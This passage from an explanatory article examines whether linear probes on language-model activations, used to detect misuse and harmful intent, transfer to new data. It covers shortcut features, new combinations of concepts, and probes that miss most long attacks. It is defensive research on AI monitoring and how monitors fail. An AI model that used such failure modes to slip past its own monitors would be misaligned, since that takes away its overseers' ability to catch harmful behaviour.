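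The remaining correlation was sometimes useful. A probe trained on Wikipedia text and applied to question answering caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a monitor of output confidence missed, though it had to flag a fifth of all cases. The correlation varied between models. It was only about 0.10 in Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 in six other configurations. A developer therefore can't assume that a type of probe that works on one model will work on its successor.

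### New combinations of familiar concepts

Linear probes may still be inadequate on new data, even though sparse autoencoders do no better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data in which the test examples were new combinations of concepts seen in training.

Suppose each training example contains either concepts A and B or concepts B and C, and a probe is trained to detect whether A is strongly present. Because C never occurs with A in the training data, the probe can improve its score by giving C a negative weight. If the test examples contain A and C together, the probe will then underestimate A in every one. Superposition makes this harder to avoid because it makes the directions for A and C overlap.

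In simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes classified new combinations of concepts with about 83 per cent accuracy. A slower method, which works out separately for each example which concepts are active, reached about 92 per cent with directions it had learned and about 97 per cent with the true directions. But with many more concepts, it learned the directions badly and was less accurate than the linear probes.

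The advantage nearly disappears on real language models. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the slower method averaged 95.8 per cent over eight text classification tasks and a linear probe averaged 95.6. On the much smaller Pythia-70m, they averaged 92.4 and 92.2. But these tasks did not test new combinations of concepts, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public natural-language dataset that withholds known combinations, so it is still unclear how much this problem affects detectors in practice. A researcher could check this for a misuse probe by training it on attacks in English and harmless requests in both English and French, then testing it on attacks in French.

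### Is reliable transfer evidence of representation?

Shortcuts depend on accidents of the data, such as the punctuation at the end of a text. If a probe still works after researchers change the topic, language, length and instructions, those accidents become worse explanations of its success. The simplest remaining explanation may be that the network has a state that varies with the property itself. Tests that reverse a correlation, like the one with square brackets, are especially informative because a probe that relied on the shortcut would do worse than chance.

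A test can rule out an explanation only if that explanation predicts a different result. Early truth probes transferred well between topics but failed on sentences with "not". A probe that relies only on punctuation would also transfer to any new collection of ChatGPT's writing with the same punctuation habits. Passing ten tests doesn't help much if the same shortcut works in all of them, and researchers can't list every shortcut in advance, as Cooney's probe on Gemma 4 showed. Researchers should also run the same tests on networks with random weights, since probes on some of these networks transferred nearly as well as probes on trained ones in the October 2026 study of image models.

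A deeper objection is that transfer doesn't show whether the state functions as a representation. A probe could detect harmful requests very well by reading a by-product that always accompanied them, even if no later layer used that by-product. Carmichael similarly says that his measure concerns what a linear probe can extract, not what the model's own computation uses.

A probe's failure to transfer is also weak evidence that the model lacks a representation. Kramár and colleagues trained two nonlinear probes of similar design on short prompts. One used a weighted average over the whole prompt and missed 88 per cent of long attacks. The other used the highest average within any short window and missed 3 per cent. Both received activations from the same Gemini model, so the difference came from how the probes combined the tokens rather than from what the model represented.

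Transfer is therefore better evidence about what a state stands for than about whether it is a representation at all. If a probe still tracks harmful intent when the topic, style and instructions would predict the opposite, "harmful intent" is a better description of what it detects than any of those. Testing whether Gemini's responses depend on that state requires an intervention. A company that only wants to detect harmful intent doesn't need that test, as long as it keeps checking the probe against newly labelled cases from its own traffic.
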